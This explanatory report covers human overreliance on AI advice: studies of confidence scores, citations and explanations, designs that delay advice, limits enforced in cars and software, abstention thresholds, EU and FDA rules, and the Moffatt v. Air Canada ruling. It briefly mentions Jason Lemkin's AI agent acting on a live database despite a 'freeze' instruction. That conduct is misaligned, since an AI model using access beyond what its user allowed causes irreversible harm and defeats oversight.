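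People with the overconfident AI got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. At first they believed 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end they believed only 19% of them and 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for how people translate a confidence score c into a belief v that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much the AI's score affects them. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69, so a person with these values would take a score of 50% to mean a 65% chance that the AI is right, and a score of 10% to mean a 29% chance. After each round, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to how far off their belief was. Someone with an overconfident AI mainly has to lower b, but someone with a reversed AI has to make w negative.

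In the reversed group, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The w values for that 44% ended close to zero, so they had stopped following the misleading score but had not learned to use it in reverse.

The task in the experiment was much easier than learning when to trust a chatbot. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that someone who used them perfectly could have told the two apart with 97% accuracy. If the scores had been only as informative as GPT-3.5's probabilities, with a similar bell-shaped spread, that person would have reached about 68%. Chatbot users also seldom get immediate feedback, and an update can change what a given level of confidence means.

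People may also understand a confidence score but not know how to act on it. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) studied this problem in *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*. Showing people the AI's uncertainty along with its recommendations improved neither their results nor their mental models, compared with showing the recommendations alone. When the researchers also explained what people and the AI were each capable of, people kept their own correct answers more often, and overall results improved somewhat. The explanation may have given people a reason to trust themselves when the AI was unsure.

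### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

A citation lets users check an AI's answer against a source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use citations to check answers. They built CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts before answering and cites the passages it used.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

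The physicians' use of CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer. None of these sources could have established that the wrong answer was correct. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians may not have reliably distinguished passages that were merely about the right disease or drug from passages that proved the answer.

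Apparent support helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Among the cases in the table, physicians saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers (121 of 171) and 48% of its wrong ones (23 of 48). But when they saw support, their acceptance rate rose by 43 percentage points for right answers and 57 for wrong ones. They relied on apparent support more heavily than was justified by how well it predicted a right answer.

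The physicians also trusted CORA too little at times. They ended up with the right answer in 141 of the 219 cases in the table, while following CORA every time would have given them 171. Even when no source seemed to support its answer, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases. The lack of support made the physicians cautious, and they rejected most of those right answers along with nearly all the wrong ones.

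The figures of 34.8% and 92% come from only 48 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, do not overlap, so chance probably does not explain the whole difference. A bigger problem is that the physicians themselves rated how well the sources supported each answer, after seeing CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the level of support. Physicians who were unsure of their own answer may have been quicker both to see support for another one and to switch, in which case the citation would not have caused the switch.

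The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none that reconsidered its own answers without CORA, so it cannot show what caused the overall improvement. Reconsidering alone does change some answers, since the counts imply that physicians abandoned a right answer six times even though CORA agreed with it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

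These physicians had to judge every source, and the relevant sentences were highlighted for them. Other users may check sources much less carefully. The search engine in the experiment by Kim and colleagues linked to its sources, but participants clicked a link for only about a third of the questions. They said they had relied on their own reading of the sources for about two-thirds of the questions. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it matched the AI's answer.

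Studies of citations seem to disagree. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, while Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust. This may be because a source can expose an error to someone who reads it carefully but reassure someone who only notices that it is there.

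Searching for sources can also improve the answers, which helps even people who never open a link. On questions drawn from recent case reports, the CORA system raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5 and from 37.5% to 60.2% for Gemma 3, a weaker model. These figures cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient.

### Do explanations help people judge or just persuade them?

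Explanations often make people accept more of an AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, though an explanation could reveal an error by showing faulty reasoning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of cases when they saw only its overall advice. This rose to 63.9% with explanations, and to 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input.

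Nearly all of that gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often, not from better judgment. Suppose people accept ten percentage points more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, they gain 7.5 points from right advice and lose 2.5 from wrong advice. The net gain is 5 points, close to the actual gain of 5.1. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same change in behavior would have produced no net gain.

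*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people given an LLM's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people shown its probabilities. The explanation group also agreed with more of the AI's right answers, 84.2% against 75.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and none of the information shown alongside the AI's prediction clearly improved accuracy.

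Explaining why the AI is unsure may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared groups of people who were given explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, or no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident in their decisions. All three were slightly less confident when the AI's certainty was low, so they did respond to the confidence signal itself.

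The explanations that do reduce overreliance are mostly ones that make an answer quicker to check, such as the path drawn through a maze in experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In a 2024 synthesis for Microsoft, Passi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about generative AI, finding that explanations designed for verification helped reduce overreliance. A paragraph arguing for a diagnosis usually doesn't make the diagnosis quicker to check, because a reader who could spot a flaw in the argument might not have needed the AI.

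### Making people think before they see the answer

If people skim explanations, a product can try to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. Two ordinary designs showed a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three other designs held the suggestion back:

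- **On demand:** people had to click a button to see it.
- **Update:** people chose first, then saw it and could change their choice.
- **Wait:** people saw it after 30 seconds.

Together, these three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary ones, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may be less helpful for users who are not inclined to check the AI's suggestions.

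People may accept fewer of an AI's errors because they resist all advice, not because they have become better at telling right advice from wrong. This may happen when they have already committed to an answer. The people who judged hotel reviews and the dermatologists who classified skin lesions answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. CORA's users accepted 64% of such advice, so answering first does not always make people resist it. None of these studies compared answering before seeing the advice with answering after. The trial by Everett and colleagues made that comparison and gave some support to showing the AI's assessment first, though its AI outperformed physicians working alone.

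Bo and colleagues later tested a different design, in which some participants received advice that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The result was also discouraging, as this did not significantly improve how selectively people followed the AI.

Delays and extra steps might work better if they appeared only when an answer was doubtful. In the example of 100 cases, an AI that could identify the 20 unusual ones could ask users to answer those before seeing its advice, and give its advice immediately on the other 80. Users would be interrupted a fifth as often and would be less likely to reject good advice on routine cases. An AI that could not identify the unusual cases would interrupt users on the wrong ones and leave most of its errors unmarked.

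## When should limits be enforced instead of explained?

Warnings, training and confidence signals work only if the user acts on them. A designer can instead build the limit into the product. If a driving system works well only on highways, the car maker can explain this in the manual, or it can prevent the system from switching on anywhere else, which works even if the driver never reads the manual.

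A product can enforce only the limits it can detect. A car can use a map to check whether it is in an area where its automated driving is designed to work. Medical software, however, cannot detect that a patient has stopped taking a medicine if the health record does not mention it. The doctor may know, so it is more useful here to tell the doctor that the software relies on the record.

### Restricting where a system works

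To restrict a driving system, designers list the conditions it can handle, such as road type, speed and weather. The car checks the conditions it can measure and lets the driver switch the system on only if they all hold. It keeps checking during the drive, and returns control to the driver or stops if one no longer holds.

Restrictions on software can be simpler. An airline can limit its chatbot to quoting the official refund policy, and a company can deny an AI agent permission to delete files. If Jason Lemkin's agent had lacked access to the live database, his mistaken belief about the word "freeze" would have been harmless.

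The drawback is that a restriction forces underreliance on everyone. It may exclude roads the system would have handled well, so a tired driver has to steer by hand. It can also create a new false belief. If a highway with worn lane markings passes the map check, a driver could assume the system can handle the road because it switched on.

### Monitoring the user's attention

Restricting the system to certain roads doesn't stop a driver from picking up a phone on a permitted highway. To detect that, the car has to monitor the driver. Some cars only check that the driver moves the steering wheel now and then, as Autopilot did. Others use a camera to estimate where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away for too long, the car typically shows a warning, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the system.

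Monitoring can help whether the driver misjudges the car or is distracted. But a camera measures where the eyes point, and a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else. Some drivers may also start to wait for the alarm before looking up.

Cameras that monitor drivers also reduce privacy and raise false alarms. If drivers are seldom dangerously inattentive, even an accurate camera can raise as many false alarms as correct ones. Drivers may learn to ignore the alarms or cover the camera, and a car that locks people out of driver assistance after repeated alarms will sometimes lock out attentive drivers. Tesla's Autopilot recall included stricter checks on drivers, but the crash data do not show whether the checks helped.

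### Declining or handing over when unsure

A model can also enforce a limit on itself by declining to answer, or by passing the case to a person, when its estimated chance of being right is too low. Researchers call this *abstention*. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and declining is worth 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 4), the threshold is 80%. If a person can take over and produce an average value of v, where a right answer is worth 1, the threshold rises to (L + v) / (1 + L), which is 90% when v is 0.5.

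Each increase in the confidence threshold for answering tends to block more right answers per error prevented than the last. Suppose a model would get 900 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. Withholding its answers to the 100 questions it is least sure about would prevent 45 errors and block 55 right answers. Withholding the next 200 as well would prevent 34 more errors and block another 166 right answers.

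| Questions the model declines | Wrong answers it gives | Right answers it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| The 100 it is least sure about | 55 | 55 |
| The 300 it is least sure about | 21 | 221 |

Declining the first 100 questions prevents 45 errors and loses 55 right answers. Declining another 200 prevents only 34 more errors and loses 166 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does almost five times as much harm as a right answer does good.

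Users may also check less once they know that the model declines when unsure. If they had been catching 60% of the original 100 errors, they would have missed 40. If the model now declines 100 questions and users catch only 20% of the remaining 55 errors, they miss 44.

All of this assumes that the model's confidence tracks whether its answers are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is harder to compute uncertainty reliably for LLMs than for earlier predictive models. If a chatbot's confidence does not track correctness, it may decline easy questions and answer hard ones wrongly, wherever the threshold is set.

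Handing control back to a person can surprise them. Woods and Sarter found that pilots were most at risk of surprise when automation acted without an immediate instruction, as a system does when it withdraws by itself. A car nearing the end of its permitted highway can warn the driver a minute ahead, but a car that suddenly can no longer detect the lane markings cannot. If the driver is slow to respond, the car needs a safe way to slow down or stop. There is usually more time when a chatbot hands over to a person, but that person still needs to know what the user asked and what the chatbot said.

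### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act relies heavily on explanation. Its strictest duties cover *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring and in some medical devices. In July 2026, the EU changed several of these duties and their dates through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The main duties to inform people are now:

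| Duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Providers of high-risk AI explain its purpose, capabilities, accuracy and limitations | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers of high-risk AI can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias | The same dates |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Organizations that provide or use AI support their staff in learning about it | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
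| Chatbot disclosure (Article 50) | People know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | August 2, 2026 |

The 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the 2028 date to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

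The European Commission's *Article 13* summarizes the instructions providers must supply to organizations using their systems. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but an overseer who is aware of the bias can still rely too much on the system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that effective safeguards will need more research on how people and AI interact. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

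The literacy duty is now weaker. Organizations previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now must take measures to support that understanding, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level of it. The EU justified the change mainly by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones.

Chatbot disclosure tells users that they are talking to an AI, but not which of its answers to doubt.

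### What the FDA recommends for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats information for clinicians as one of four conditions for exempting software from medical device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from January 29, explains all four. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must support a clinician's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

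To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. The test results should help clinicians spot groups of patients for whom the software's performance is untested or highly variable. For each patient, the software should flag problems such as missing or unexpected data. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first to avoid overloading clinicians.

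Explanation is not enough when a decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that clinicians have too little time to review an urgent recommendation, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion and is still regulated as a device. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it does intend to enforce them for software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language that also automatically disqualified time-critical software under the third criterion.

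Systems that read mammograms or tissue samples are devices because they analyze images, no matter how well their makers explain them. Device regulation gives the FDA oversight of the product itself, though it does not necessarily require a built-in limit.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that people who had "already travelled" could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, but never got the refund.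 An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission." He held that the airline was responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

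The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on its site. Rivers found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or have to check one against the other. The tribunal found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives organizations only limited protection, but the ruling did not test a disclaimer. Air Canada pointed to a correct page elsewhere on its site, and the ruling mentions no notice that the chatbot could be wrong. Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to trust the chatbot because he had no reason to know that one part of the site was less accurate than another. A clear warning beside the answer might have weakened that finding, though the airline would still have had to take reasonable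 care to be accurate.

The ruling also leaves open whether a contract term could have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so this defense failed for lack of evidence. In a legal mailing list thread that included Daly, members asked whether such a term would hold up against a consumer. On the same list, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and advises companies to warn consumers of an AI's limitations and to train the AI to be accurate.

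### Who should bear the risk of misuse?

One view is that adults who know a system's limits should bear the risk of ignoring them. Looking away from the road is the driver's choice, not the car maker's, and a restriction aimed at inattentive drivers also makes the car less useful to careful ones. If companies paid for every accident, users would have less reason to take care. Shaw and Nave's results give this some support, since participants who were paid for right answers and got feedback rejected a chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often as other participants did. Courts likewise expect lawyers to verify their citations, whatever tool they use.

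The opposing view is that foreseeable misuse is a design fault. A company with a million users can be sure that some will stop paying attention, even if it cannot predict which ones. The company can often prevent the harm with less effort than its users can. Air Canada could have corrected one answer, while each customer would have had to check everything the chatbot told them. Misuse can also hurt people who never agreed to any risk, such as Naibel Benavides, who died in the Florida Autopilot crash. Ibrahim and colleagues add that user education may bring diminishing returns when the design encourages overreliance.

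Companies can also create the false belief themselves. Blanchard and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

EU law now makes providers responsible for foreseeable misuse in one area. The July 2026 regulation bans AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. A warning to users would not be enough. However, the rule mainly concerns deliberate abuse, so it offers little guidance on who should be liable when a user honestly misjudges what an AI can do.

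The hardest cases involve people who received a warning and still misjudged the system or lost concentration. General warnings have a weak effect on behavior, so a company that relies on one can expect many users to keep making the same mistakes. That is a reason to enforce a limit where the product can detect the problem and the harm is serious. Where only the user can see the problem, the user has to keep some of the responsibility. A court can also divide the responsibility, as the Florida jury did between the driver and Tesla.

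### Have the legal duties reduced errors?

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these EU or FDA disclosure rules, as written, reduces errors. The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The text that weakened the literacy duty cites the burden on companies but does not discuss the duty's effect on errors.

Some experiments tested similar measures. The 20-hour AI course did not fully protect physicians from ChatGPT's flawed advice, which suggests that literacy training alone is not enough. In a later trial, accuracy figures combined with case-by-case reliability ratings helped physicians. These resemble the accuracy figures that Article 13 requires and the patient-specific information that the FDA recommends, though the trial did not test either measure alone.

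The FDA's claim that automation bias increases in urgent situations rests on a 2004 conference paper. In an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians with a time limit accepted about as many wrong recommendations as those without one. But a timed fictional case differs from a real emergency, so the FDA may still be right.

Lawyers had a duty to verify their citations long before chatbots existed, and judges have enforced it with fines. Still, Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI fabrications had grown to 1,434 cases by May 2026. It is unclear from this total whether the fines made lawyers more careful, because it includes people who represented themselves and does not account for how many more people now use AI to prepare court documents.
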